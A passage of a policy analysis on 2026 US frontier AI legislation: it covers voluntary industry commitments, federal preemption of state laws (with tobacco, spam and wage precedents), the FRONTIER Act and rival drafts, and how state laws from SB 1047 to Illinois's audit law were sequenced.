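The timing doesn't strongly support reading this as a case of forestalling, even though the voluntary promise and the blocking of the law came on the same day. Roll Call reported that the White House released the accord later that day, after Cruz had objected. The bill's supporters had also already run out of time. Two weeks earlier, Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, had described the chance of action before the November elections as "essentially shut".

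Cruz gave several reasons, and none of those reported was the accord:

- The bill would give too much authority to the board and the Commerce Department, where Cruz wanted a role for "independent judges".
- Federal standards also had to deal with the "patchwork" of state laws.
- America was in an economic and ideological race with China.
- Congress shouldn't legislate hastily or without involving both parties.

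Cruz was also working on a rival bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar and the Senate majority leader, John Thune. The stated reasons may not be the real ones, and Cruz knew about the White House meeting. But the first two reasons match positions that he and other Republicans had long held.

The rival bill is a better test because it had a better chance of becoming law. Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, called it the most likely vehicle for action that year. In mid-September, senators were debating a proposal that would have let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). Those talks had stalled before anyone signed the accord. Everett and Gold (2026) reported the standstill early on the 29th in *Bipartisan AI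 safety talks stall out in Senate*. Cruz said the parties still had no agreement and that a committee couldn't take up the bill until after the election.

Even without the accord, Warner's bill had almost no chance of passing that week, and the rival bill had no chance of reaching a committee before November. The probability of an autumn law, *p*, was so close to zero that the accord could hardly reduce it. The chance of a law the following year was higher, so the accord might have mattered more for that. House Speaker Mike Johnson's praise for the companies' promises shows how a politician can use such promises in place of legislation. In simulations based on the experiments with voluntary programmes, Malhotra (2019) found that support for strict rules prevailed in 68% of cases without self-regulation, but in only 16% when a whole industry made a shallow promise.

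The companies also had reason to look ahead. In *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington*, Gold (2026) reported three days after the signing that industry leaders were bracing for a Congress controlled by Democrats. A promise made in September could be an easy way to weaken a campaign for binding rules that would begin in January. It could also be what executives settled for after failing to get a law. PBS News reported two weeks before the signing that some of them had been calling for regulation while Trump and Congress held back.

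Some legislators kept pursuing binding rules after the accord. Warner promised to keep pushing the bill (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). On the day of the signing, Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, called for mandatory testing, and in November House members from both parties outlined their own bill. The accord may have reduced demand for binding rules elsewhere, but not among the legislators who already wanted them most.

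### When a promise becomes the text of a law

Defenders reply that voluntary commitments supply the content of later laws. Companies find out which practices work, and legislators can then require them. A company that already bears the cost of a practice also has a reason to want its competitors bound by it. Senator Thom Tillis, a Republican, described this path on the day of the accord. He suggested that the industry work out which "self-imposed regs" it could operate within, perhaps followed by some form of certification.

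Safety frameworks are the best test of this argument. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023, OpenAI and Google followed, and the Seoul commitments spread the practice. California and New York then made frameworks a legal requirement, and Anthropic endorsed the California bill before it passed. The voluntary stage probably helped, because legislators could copy a document that the largest developers already had and could hardly call unworkable. California's law also added fines of up to $1 million for companies that violate their own frameworks, whereas companies that ignored their Seoul promises faced only embarrassment.

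But California and New York left out the most demanding commitment. Companies had promised in Seoul to stop developing or deploying a model if they couldn't keep its risks within their limits. California's law has no such requirement. New York's legislature passed a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final version of the law omits it. The European code of practice kept the idea, and companies that sign it commit to go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. The code's drafters had more leverage than the promises alone would have given them, because Europe already had a binding AI Act for it to spell out.

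Governments also don't always turn companies' voluntary commitments into law when they intend to. Britain's Labour party promised binding rules for the most powerful AI models before it won the 2024 election. Ministers then said they would give the companies' voluntary agreements legal force, but no bill had appeared by the end of 2025.

Legislators are most likely to copy the September accord's provision for an external auditor next. Six companies have already agreed to hire one, so a law requiring audits would cost them little extra. The law's effect would depend on terms the accord leaves open, especially who may act as an auditor and what happens after a bad report. If companies settle those questions through their own practice before Congress takes them up, opponents of a stricter audit law will be able to say that a working system already exists.

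## Weak laws that forbid stronger ones

A weak law may make legislators less eager to pass a stricter one, but it usually leaves them free to do so. Some weak laws, however, forbid stricter ones. If Congress requires developers to publish safety frameworks and forbids states to require anything more, California can't require developers to be licensed, even if most Californians want it to.

### Floors and ceilings

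Preemption means a higher level of government overrides the laws of a lower one. Congress can preempt state laws because the US Constitution makes federal law supreme. Congress can write a rule as a floor, which states may exceed, or as a ceiling, which they may not. If federal law gave developers 15 days to report a serious accident, a floor would let New York demand the report within 72 hours, but a ceiling would not. Congress can also impose a moratorium, which forbids state rules without putting a federal rule in their place.

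Courts sometimes find that a federal law limits what states can require, even when Congress never said so explicitly. In the 1980s, federal regulators let carmakers choose between airbags and other automatic restraints. A driver whose 1987 Honda had no airbag sued the company, but the Supreme Court ruled in *Geier v. American Honda* (2000) that the suit conflicted with the choice regulators had deliberately given carmakers. A federal AI law could therefore restrict the states without mentioning them.

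Suppose there is a 30% chance that a large state will adopt licensing by 2030 and, independently, a 10% chance that Congress will. The chance that at least one of them does is 37%. If Congress first passes a weak law with a ceiling, the states' chance falls to zero and the overall chance falls to 10%, unless the weak law also changes what Congress does later. To make up for the ceiling, the weak law would have to raise Congress's chance from 10% to 37%.

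A federal ceiling blocks stronger measures even if voters stay worried and legislators have plenty of time. Congress can repeal the ceiling, but that requires the approval of the House, the Senate and usually the president, and the companies that benefit from it will lobby to keep it.

### The cigarette warning of 1965

In January 1964 the US Surgeon General reported that smoking caused lung cancer in men. By June the FTC had issued a rule that would have required every pack and advertisement to carry a warning that smoking was dangerous and might cause death from cancer and other diseases. Some states and cities were considering warnings of their own.

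The tobacco companies turned to Congress. The Federal Cigarette Labeling and Advertising Act of 1965 replaced the FTC's rule with a milder warning, required only on packs: "Caution: Cigarette Smoking May Be Hazardous to Your Health." The Act barred states, cities and federal agencies from requiring any other health statement on packs or, until July 1969, any health statement in advertisements. The companies also expected the label to help them in court, because a smoker who had seen a warning would find it harder to blame the manufacturer.

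This is one of the clearest cases of crowding out, because the FTC had already written the stronger rule. The rule might have failed anyway, since the companies disputed the agency's authority to issue it, but it had a real chance of taking effect until the 1965 law blocked it.

The 1969 expiry date then helped strengthen the law. As it approached, the FTC proposed a tougher warning for advertisements, and the broadcasting regulator proposed banning cigarette commercials. Congress responded with a law that took the commercials off radio and television from January 1971 and changed the warning from "may be hazardous" to "is dangerous". But the same law also restricted state advertising rules more broadly and removed the restriction's expiry date.

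American cigarette packs didn't mention cancer until 1985, when four rotating warnings replaced the single one. The FTC's rule would have put the word on them twenty years earlier. In 2009 Congress let states restrict when, where and how companies advertise cigarettes. It also ordered large picture warnings, but lawsuits by tobacco companies kept them off packs for more than a decade.

The ceiling also blocked state and local measures that nobody had thought of in 1965. In 2001 the Supreme Court used it to strike down Massachusetts rules against outdoor cigarette advertisements near schools. New York City later required shops to display pictures of diseased organs where they sold cigarettes, and a federal appeals court struck down the requirement in 2012. States could still raise tobacco taxes and ban smoking indoors, and many did both. Those measures probably reduced smoking more than a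 stronger label would have.

Courts took decades to settle how the labelling law affected lawsuits. Rose Cipollone, a New Jersey woman who had smoked since the 1940s, sued three tobacco companies in 1983 and died of lung cancer the following year. A federal appeals court held in 1986 that the law barred claims that companies should have given smokers more warning after 1965, and other courts followed it. In 1992 the Supreme Court decided that the 1965 law hadn't barred such claims at all, and that the 1969 law barred them only where they rested on a failure to give stronger warnings in advertising or promotion. Claims of fraud, conspiracy and broken promises could go ahead. Smokers had thus lost some valid claims for years because courts read the law as barring more than it did.

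A federal law on AI safety frameworks could similarly weaken lawsuits over harm that models cause. A company might argue that a court can't find its precautions inadequate if they meet the federal standard. Whether that argument works would depend heavily on a few words in the preemption clause.

### The spam law that California never used

In September 2003 California passed the strictest spam law in the country. From 1 January 2004, advertisers would have needed people's consent before sending them commercial email, and recipients could have sued for $1,000 per illegal message.

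President George W. Bush signed the federal CAN-SPAM Act on 16 December 2003, and it took effect on the day California's law would have. The federal law lets advertisers email anyone until that person asks them to stop, a system known as opt-out. It requires honest subject lines, a postal address and a working way to unsubscribe. Recipients can't sue under it, though the FTC, state officials and internet providers can. It overrides state laws that specifically regulate commercial email, except where they prohibit falsehood or deception.

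The CAN-SPAM Act was a consensus measure that the Senate first passed by 97 votes to 0. Its opponents called it the "You Can Spam" Act. Filtering companies estimated that spam made up somewhat over half of all email when the law took effect and more than two-thirds by the end of 2004. One of those companies, MX Logic, found that only about 3% of unsolicited commercial email complied with the law that year.

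California's opt-in spam law was two weeks from taking effect, so the federal law clearly crowded it out. It is less certain that Californians lost much protection. Many spammers hid their identities or worked abroad, and a stricter rule wouldn't have made them easier to find. European countries adopted opt-in rules at about the same time and still received large amounts of spam. Better filters eventually did the most to reduce the spam reaching people's inboxes.

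Californians certainly lost the right to refuse, in advance, advertising from companies that obey the law. Federal appeals courts also read the exception for deception narrowly. In 2006 and 2009 they threw out state-law claims over errors in commercial emails that didn't amount to real deception. The federal rule was still opt-out more than twenty years after it was enacted.

### A federal floor for wages

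The Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938 set a national minimum wage and expressly left states and cities free to set higher ones. Congress last raised the federal rate in 2009, to $7.25 an hour. About 30 states now require more, and Washington State's minimum is above $17.

A floor can thus stay weak for many years without stopping stricter laws elsewhere. It may still reduce pressure on Congress, since workers in high-wage states have less reason to campaign for a federal increase. It also leaves workers in other states with only the federal minimum, so a floor is a poor substitute for a strong national law where state legislatures won't act.

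A floor is also easy to apply to wages, because an employer can pay one rate in Seattle and another in Houston. A frontier developer usually trains a model once and releases it nationwide, so it may follow the strictest state's rules everywhere. Supporters of a ceiling therefore argue that a few state legislatures should not decide national AI policy.

### Attempts to halt state AI laws

The first major attempt to preempt state AI laws had no federal safety rules attached. In 2025 Republicans added a ten-year moratorium to a budget bill. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, it would have stopped states from enforcing most laws that restricted AI models or automated decisions, but let them keep laws that made AI easier to use. Negotiators tried to save the moratorium by cutting it to five years, but in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

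Supporters tried again that autumn to block state AI laws through the annual defence bill, but *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* reports that this failed too. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that had them. A president can't repeal a state law by executive order, so the frontier AI laws of California and New York stayed on the books.

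These defeats made a trade more attractive. In *A Preemption Deal Worth Making*, Leicht urged safety advocates to accept fairly broad preemption in exchange for narrow but strong federal rules on frontier models. In Leicht's view, a fair deal would include at least light testing before release, and copying California's law into federal law would not be enough. The argument rested on a forecast that as voters came to care more about AI, they would focus on jobs and children, and politicians would neglect catastrophic risk.

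The forecast has proved only partly correct. Jobs and child safety did become major issues, but catastrophic risk was central to the public alarm of September 2026, and that year's federal bills went further than the trade Leicht had proposed.

### The federal proposals of 2026

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June. Two days earlier, OpenAI had proposed a federal framework. *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes OpenAI's approach as "reverse federalism", in which Congress would put recent and pending state laws into federal law.

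The House draft did much the same. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, companies with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish and follow a safety framework. They would also have to hire auditors licensed by CAISI to judge whether the framework was good enough and whether the company followed it. Developers would have to report serious incidents, and employees who reported violations would have legal protection. The summary lists no power to block a model.

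In return, the draft would override for three years state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the override would cover the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, a California law that makes developers summarise their training data, and part of another California law on watermarks. General laws, such as those on fraud or negligence, would still apply, as would laws on how people use AI.

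The boundary is hard to draw. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that a state law on how companies offer chatbots to the public would probably survive, but one that required changes to a chatbot's training might not.

#### The FRONTIER Act

On 23 July the same sponsors introduced a narrower but stronger bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets duties according to a developer's size:

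- Anyone who trains a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations must publish a report on it before or at release and tell the government about serious incidents.
- Companies with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years must also publish and follow a framework and pay for a yearly audit.
- Companies with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending must also hire a licensed verifier, who decides whether their precautions are adequate.

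The bill would let the Commerce Secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. This means a present or impending risk that the model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it with a new finding each time. Violations could cost a company $10 million a day, and wilful violators could go to prison.

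The Commerce Department could also tighten some rules without returning to Congress. A new under secretary would set minimum requirements for frameworks and review them every year. Daniel King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, favours the bill partly because licensed verifiers, unlike a standard written into law, can adapt as models change.

However, the under secretary could raise but not lower the thresholds that decide which companies and models the law covers. If better methods made it possible to train a dangerous model with 10<sup>25</sup> operations, only Congress could extend the law to it.

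The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits, and incident reporting. This restriction is narrower than the June draft's but has no end date. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the three state frontier laws as the restriction's targets. The audit clause appears to be broader than its title suggests, because it covers requirements to obtain "approval" before developing or releasing a model. It would probably block a state licensing law. The act would leave in place state rules on how people use AI and general laws that don't single out AI developers.

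The bill also dropped the June draft's whistleblower protections. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* points out that an employee could still report a danger through the bill's official channel but might lose their job for it.

#### From September to November

In September, Senate negotiators were working on a third proposal that would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. Stan, relaying a Reuters report, wrote that the draft would let the government block the release of models it judged unsafe and let companies challenge the decision in federal court. The draft would override state AI laws, but the negotiators had published no text, so its scope and duration were unknown. They were still arguing over how much power the government should have and who should run the safety tests.

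The draft that Anthropic circulated in Congress became public on 16 October. Under it, a federal court would decide whether to block a model. According to Hashim, the court would have to weigh the harm a blocking order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objected that the draft didn't tell the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model available.

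Anthropic's draft would preempt much the same state laws as the FRONTIER Act, and would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. Hashim also credited the draft with improvements on the FRONTIER Act, including better security rules and provisions for models that escape containment or automate AI research.

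House members who published plans in November moved towards a federal minimum standard that would let states keep stronger laws. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer outlined one such package, which includes an emergency power to stop dangerous models. Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act on 19 November, and the full text was to follow, according to an announcement carried by Targeted News Service.

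| Proposal | Main duties | Power to block a model | State laws overridden | For how long | Could an agency tighten the rules? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act draft, June | Frameworks, incident reports, licensed auditors, whistleblower protection | None listed | Laws specifically on developing AI models | Three years | In part, through rules that implement the duties |
| FRONTIER Act, July | Frameworks, incident reports, audits, licensed verifiers for the largest companies | Commerce Secretary, by emergency order | New duties on disclosure, outside audits and incident reports | No end date | Yes, but it could not extend the law to smaller models or companies |
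| Senate draft, September | Duty of care | Yes, but negotiators had not settled its extent | State AI laws; details not public | Not public | Not public |
| Anthropic draft, October | Outside evaluation, security rules | A federal court, at the Commerce Department's request | Frontier safety laws and state powers to suspend a model | Until Congress changes it | No standards for evaluators or safe models |
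| House plans, November | Frameworks and incident reports, with penalties in the Jacobs plan | Emergency power in the Jacobs plan | Stronger state laws survive | Does not arise | Depends on the final texts |

None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the House sent the July bill to two committees on the day its sponsors introduced it. If Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in early January, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

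### What a weak federal law could close off

In a statement quoted by Roll Call, Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the June draft would turn the current floor on state AI laws into a federal ceiling. He argued that Congress had stalled on technology for two decades while the states had acted. The history of online privacy law supports this view. Congress never passed the general law that the FTC requested in 2000, but many states have passed their own. If Congress had passed a weak privacy law that year and barred states from going further, those state laws might not exist.

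Bullock's criticism in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) is more revealing because he liked much of the same draft. He called it the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed but judged that its sweeping preemption would make it do more harm than good. A few weeks later, the FRONTIER Act partly addressed this objection by overriding fewer laws. It also added a power to block models, which is stronger than anything the states had passed.

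Preemption also stops states from experimenting. CSIS found that states were serving as "laboratories of democracy" by trying different approaches to AI. Illinois required outside audits after California and New York had removed them from their bills, and federal proposals then took up the idea. A federal ceiling in 2025 would have blocked the Illinois requirement, and one in 2027 could keep another state from trying a measure that nobody in Congress has yet proposed.

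Much depends on whether the federal rules can change without a new act of Congress. Nat Purser of AVERI, an organisation that works on AI auditing, argued that a law that preempts many state safety laws should at least create a federal system that can evolve. Anthropic's draft falls short of this standard most clearly. It would stop the states from tightening the rules and give the Commerce Department no power to set standards, although the company expects AI to advance very quickly. The FRONTIER Act does better because the department could update the requirements for frameworks, though it could not extend them to smaller models.

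A ceiling can also remove a source of pressure on industry. A company that faces different laws in several states has a reason to support a federal law and may accept stricter rules to get one. The company has much less reason to bargain once it has a single national standard. Advocates who trade preemption for a weak law therefore give up one of the few things they can offer for a stronger one.

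### Anthropic's answer

Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, conceded that the draft's preemption language was "not precise enough" and said the company would revise it, which could fix the clause that stops states from suspending models. He suggested that future policy proposals would address some of the other criticisms. That is less reassuring, because a later proposal would also have to pass Congress, and if the current draft had already become law, states could not fill the gap in the meantime.

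A better defence of the draft's limits on officials is that a government that can block models for safety could also block them to punish a company it dislikes. Hashim described Anthropic as the target of a capricious executive branch, and the writer Zvi Mowshowitz thought Anthropic worried more about government action against itself than about whether officials could enforce rules on everyone. Under the FRONTIER Act, ordinary courts couldn't review a provisional order until a final one replaced it, so a company might lose several weeks of business to an order with no good basis. The company could still ask for a hearing within the Commerce Department or argue that the law itself was unconstitutional.

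Fear that federal officials will misuse their powers is a reason to have judges check their decisions, but not to stop California from requiring audits or to forbid the Commerce Department to set standards for auditors.

### The case for one national rule

Supporters of a national standard first point to the cost of complying with many state laws. State legislators introduced more than 1,000 AI bills in 2025 but passed only a small share. Representative Erin Houchin, a Republican supporter of the June draft, warned in *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) that America could regulate itself into falling behind China "through a patchwork of fifty different state laws". Even modest differences between laws cost money, because lawyers have to track each one and staff must file separate reports.

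These costs are small for frontier developers. The strictest state duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, and the three frontier laws require similar documents. The burden could be much heavier for a small company that faces many different state laws on hiring software or chatbots. The FRONTIER Act would do little for that company because it would override only state rules on catastrophic risk.

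Direct conflicts between the state frontier laws are also hard to find. California gives a developer 15 days to report most serious incidents, while New York and Illinois give 72 hours. A company that reports within 72 hours meets all three deadlines. A direct conflict would arise if one state required a company to publish details of its safety tests and another forbade it. States could well pass laws like that, and Congress could preempt those laws and still let states set stricter rules.

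The argument that federal regulators would be more competent is stronger. Federal agencies have classified information about biological weapons and foreign hackers, which state officials usually can't see. The June draft would also let CAISI pay technical experts more than the normal civil service scale, which a state regulator would struggle to match. And a model that one state blocks may remain available in the other 49, so a power to stop a dangerous release makes the most sense at the national level.

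These are good reasons for Congress to act, but they don't by themselves require a ceiling. Congress could create a capable federal regulator, let companies send a single incident report to every government that needs it, and allow states to demand more. The Clean Air Act generally stops states from setting their own standards for new cars, but lets California seek permission for stricter ones, which other states may then copy. Carmakers therefore face at most two sets of standards. An AI law could make a similar compromise by allowing one stricter state standard alongside the federal one.

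The remaining argument for a ceiling is political. Many Republicans want federal law to replace the patchwork of state laws, and a bill without preemption might not get enough of their votes. Some safety advocates accept that a ceiling could be worth having in return for the right concessions. Americans for Responsible Innovation, whose president attacked the June draft, includes narrow, conditional preemption in its principles for a federal law. It also insists that the government keep the power to act when private auditors fail.

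Under those terms, overriding state laws is much easier to justify in the FRONTIER Act than in Anthropic's draft, because the Act gives the government that power. A state that lost its audit law would be covered by a stronger federal one. It would be worse off only if it had been about to require something the federal law leaves out, such as approval before release.

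## How early measures can prepare stronger ones

A weak law that leaves legislators free to go further can also make the next law easier to pass. Policy feedback is political scientists' term for the ways an existing policy changes later politics. Reformers can plan for it through policy sequencing, which means adopting measures in an order meant to weaken opposition to stricter ones. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) call California's SB 53 "a critical first step that will inform the policies that follow" in *Trust but Verify*, a guide to implementing the law.

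### How one law changes the politics of the next

Paul Pierson set out the theory in *When Effect Becomes Cause* (1993). A policy gives some people money, jobs or authority, which they want to defend and can use in politics. It also changes how people understand a problem and whom they expect to solve it. Social Security, for example, gave older Americans a steady income and a shared interest in voting to protect it.

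Jonas Meckling, Nina Kelsey, Eric Biber and John Zysman applied this idea to business in *Winning Coalitions for Climate Policy* (2015). They argued that subsidies and quotas for renewable energy create companies that profit from cleaner power and then support a price on carbon. California required utilities to buy renewable electricity in 2002 and passed a law limiting its total emissions in 2006. When oil companies paid for a ballot measure to suspend the limit in 2010, clean-energy investors helped the measure's opponents raise about three times as much money as its supporters. About 62% of voters chose to keep the limit.

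A law that only makes developers publish documents creates few companies that would gain from stronger rules, but outside auditing could become an industry. In 2026 California passed SB 813, which sets up a voluntary system of independent verifiers. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, an organisation called Fathom sponsored the bill, AI safety groups supported it and technology trade associations opposed it. A companion law, AB 1405, lets only registered auditors offer AI audits, according to Transparency Coalition. Those auditors will have a reason to lobby for compulsory audits.

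An early law can also build up an agency. Winter and Bullock argue in *Radical Optionality* that governments will need years to develop the capacity to govern very powerful AI, so they can't wait until such systems exist. Officials who have spent three years reading safety frameworks would be better prepared to run a licensing scheme than officials without that experience. They may also ask for more authority. SB 53 requires California's technology department to annually recommend updates to the law (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, 2025).

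Complying with an early law can make a stronger one cheaper to follow later. Suppose an audit would cost a company $10 million, including $7 million for the written procedures and test records the auditor needs. The company might spend $5 million on lobbying to avoid that cost. If an earlier law already requires those procedures and records, an audit law adds only $3 million, and the same lobbying campaign is no longer worth paying for.

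New information can increase demand for rules as well as reduce resistance to them. An incident-reporting law might uncover a series of near-disasters that companies would otherwise have kept quiet. But the public may not hear about them. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version the state senate sent to the house, exempts incident reports from freedom-of-information requests. Officials can pass reports to legislators, but the public gets only anonymised summaries, starting in 2029. Legislators may therefore learn much more than the voters who could put pressure on them.

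Finally, people may get used to a policy. Stockholm tried out a charge for driving into the city centre in the first half of 2006. Only about a third of residents had supported the charge beforehand, but a narrow majority voted to keep it that September, and by 2011 support was around 70%. Traffic had fallen by about a fifth, so residents had seen a benefit. But they had got used to the strict measure itself, whereas getting used to published safety frameworks gives people no experience of licensing.

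In *Sequencing to Ratchet Up Climate Policy Stringency* (2018), Michael Pahle and colleagues group the obstacles to strict climate policy into four kinds: high costs, opposition from those who would lose, weak institutions, and the fear that other countries will benefit without acting. An early measure helps if it reduces an obstacle that blocks the next measure. SB 53 may reduce costs and give officials experience, but it does nothing about the fear that limits on American developers would let Chinese ones get ahead. Policy might therefore move easily from frameworks to audits but still stop well short of a pause.

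### When feedback protects the weak rule

People who benefit from a policy usually defend it, and it may not be the policy reformers ultimately wanted. Many of the officials who designed Medicare, the American public health insurance for older people, saw it as a first step towards insurance for everyone. Congress created it in 1965 and extended it to many disabled people in 1972. More than fifty years later, most working Americans still get their insurance through their employers. Many of these workers have reasons to resist a public replacement, as do employers and insurers. Once Medicare covered older people, the campaign for universal insurance also lost the group with the most sympathetic case for public coverage.

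A pension system can become locked in for a different reason, even if nobody likes it. In a pay-as-you-go system, today's workers pay for today's pensioners, so switching to individual savings accounts would make one generation pay twice, once for its parents and once for itself.

An AI audit industry could protect a weak rule in the same way. Auditors who are paid to check whether companies follow the companies' own frameworks have little reason to campaign for government inspectors. Companies that have built large compliance departments around one kind of document will object to replacing it. Bommasani and colleagues warned that early policy choices can create "enduring path dependencies", so they argued for choosing the first design carefully. Singer and colleagues similarly argue that acting too soon risks entrenching policies that don't work.

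An early measure's effect on a later one depends largely on whether the later one uses it or replaces it. An audit is more useful once a company has a detailed framework to check, so a framework law should make audits more attractive. A ban on training larger models doesn't need a published framework, and if frameworks already prevent some accidents, a ban would prevent fewer. Frameworks could help or hinder licensing, because a regulator could base its decisions on them, or companies could cite them as proof that no regulator is needed.

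### What happened before carbon pricing

Climate policy offers many more cases than AI. Meckling and colleagues found that roughly two-thirds of the governments with a carbon tax or emissions-trading system had first adopted policies to support renewable energy. Manuel Linsenmeier, Adil Mohommad and Gregor Schwerhoff studied the G20 economies and other large emitters more systematically in *Policy Sequencing Towards Carbon Pricing Among the World's Largest Emitters* (2022). They found that every country with a national carbon price had adopted it late, after almost all other types of climate policy. Countries that introduced a carbon price in a given year also had significantly more climate policies in place than countries that didn't.

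The order of adoption alone is weak evidence that easy measures prepare hard ones, because easy measures tend to come first even if they have no effect on hard ones. Suppose a country has a 30% chance each year of adopting a subsidy and a 5% chance of adopting a carbon price, and neither affects the other. The subsidy will come first in about 85% of countries, the carbon price will come first in about 10%, and the rest will adopt both in the same year. So two-thirds of countries might adopt the easy measure first even if sequencing had no effect.

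Countries that adopted a carbon price had more earlier policies than countries that didn't, which is somewhat better evidence because it includes a comparison group. But governments whose voters care about the climate will adopt more climate policies of every kind, including carbon prices. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to find countries that adopted subsidies for reasons unrelated to concern about climate change, such as a sudden need to replace imported gas, and see whether those countries were more likely to adopt a carbon price later.

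In a 2023 paper on how carbon pricing spreads, Linsenmeier, Mohommad and Schwerhoff also found that countries were more likely to adopt it after others had. A measure can therefore enable a stronger one abroad even if it has little effect at home, which matters for the American states.

Survey experiments are less favorable to sequencing. For *Constant Carbon Pricing Increases Support for Climate Action Compared to Ramping Up Costs Over Time* (2020), Michael Bechtel, Kenneth Scheve and Elisabeth van Lieshout asked people in France, Germany, Britain and the United States about climate policies whose household costs either stayed constant or rose over time. For the same average cost, majorities in all four countries supported constant costs, and rising costs got little support, although many economists and politicians had assumed that a gradual start would be more popular. A government that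 announces a series of ever-stricter steps at the outset may therefore lose support for the first one.

In carbon-tax experiments by Hagmann and colleagues, people who first considered a green default supported the tax less, which is the opposite of what sequencing should do. But these surveys can only test effects on public opinion over a few minutes, which is too short for companies to profit from the first policy, agencies to learn from it, or costs to fall. Meckling and Pahle's argument relies mostly on those slower effects, so the surveys don't refute it. The results do suggest that advocates shouldn't count on voters to demand the second step.

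### From SB 1047 to the Illinois audits

The American state laws on frontier AI began with a demanding bill, SB 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener introduced in California in February 2024. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) describes an early version that put duties on developers and on companies that supply computing power, and created a state body to oversee them. Amendments in August removed the separate oversight agency and limited when the state could sue before harm had occurred. The bill still required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, to be able to shut a model down, and to undergo yearly audits. According to CSIS, experts thought that even strong European supporters of AI safety would have found it too burdensome.

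| | SB 1047, California | SB 53, California | RAISE Act, New York | SB 315, Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Vetoed, September 2024 | Signed, September 2025 | Signed, December 2025; amended in 2026 | Signed, July 2026 |
| Main duties | Safety plan, reasonable care, shutdown, incident reports | Published framework, incident reports, whistleblower protection | Published framework, faster incident reports | Published framework, incident reports, whistleblower protection |
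| Independent audit | Yearly, compulsory | Optional; the company discloses whether it used outsiders | Optional, as in California | Yearly, compulsory from 2028 |
| Main change from the bill before | – | No duty of care, shutdown duty or rules for computing providers | An oversight office; no whistleblower protection | Audits; whistleblower protection returns |
| Industry positions | OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it; Anthropic thought the benefits probably outweighed the costs | Anthropic endorsed it; trade groups opposed it | NetChoice, a trade group, urged a veto | OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it; trade groups opposed it |

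After the veto of SB 1047, legislators looked for a less demanding bill. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) judged that state bills had moved from liability towards transparency partly because of the controversy over SB 1047. SB 53 also became weaker before it reached the governor. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes this to lobbying by the technology industry.

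Some companies opposed even the lighter version. A vice president of the Software & Information Industry Association called it "overly prescriptive and burdensome", according to Route Fifty's *California, New York could become first states to enact laws* (2025). NetChoice, whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, asked New York's governor to veto the RAISE Act. Measures that count as consensus in 2026 were still somewhat contested in 2025, which is weak evidence that passing a law makes it look more normal.

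New York's main addition was an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. The state dropped its audit clause after months of negotiation heavily influenced by industry, according to *Show Your Work* (2026) from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights.

Illinois kept its audits. The Illinois General Assembly's text is quite specific about them:

- The auditor must be technically competent, and neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other.
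- The developer may not make payment depend on the result.
- The auditor gets access to the unredacted versions of everything the company publishes under the law.
- Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

Large developers must also send the state a summary of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

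Illinois's audits are weaker than the ones in SB 1047, though both are yearly and compulsory. California's auditors would have checked compliance with a law that required reasonable care. Illinois's auditors check whether a company has a framework and follows it, so a company with a vague framework can easily comply. NYU Stern gives the example of a developer that says it "may" consult outside experts, which leaves an auditor nothing to verify. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress’s Best* points out that even under that federal bill, only the very largest developers would face more than a compliance check.

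The Illinois law also reserves AI regulation to the state, so Chicago can no longer pass stricter rules of its own, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

### What drove each step

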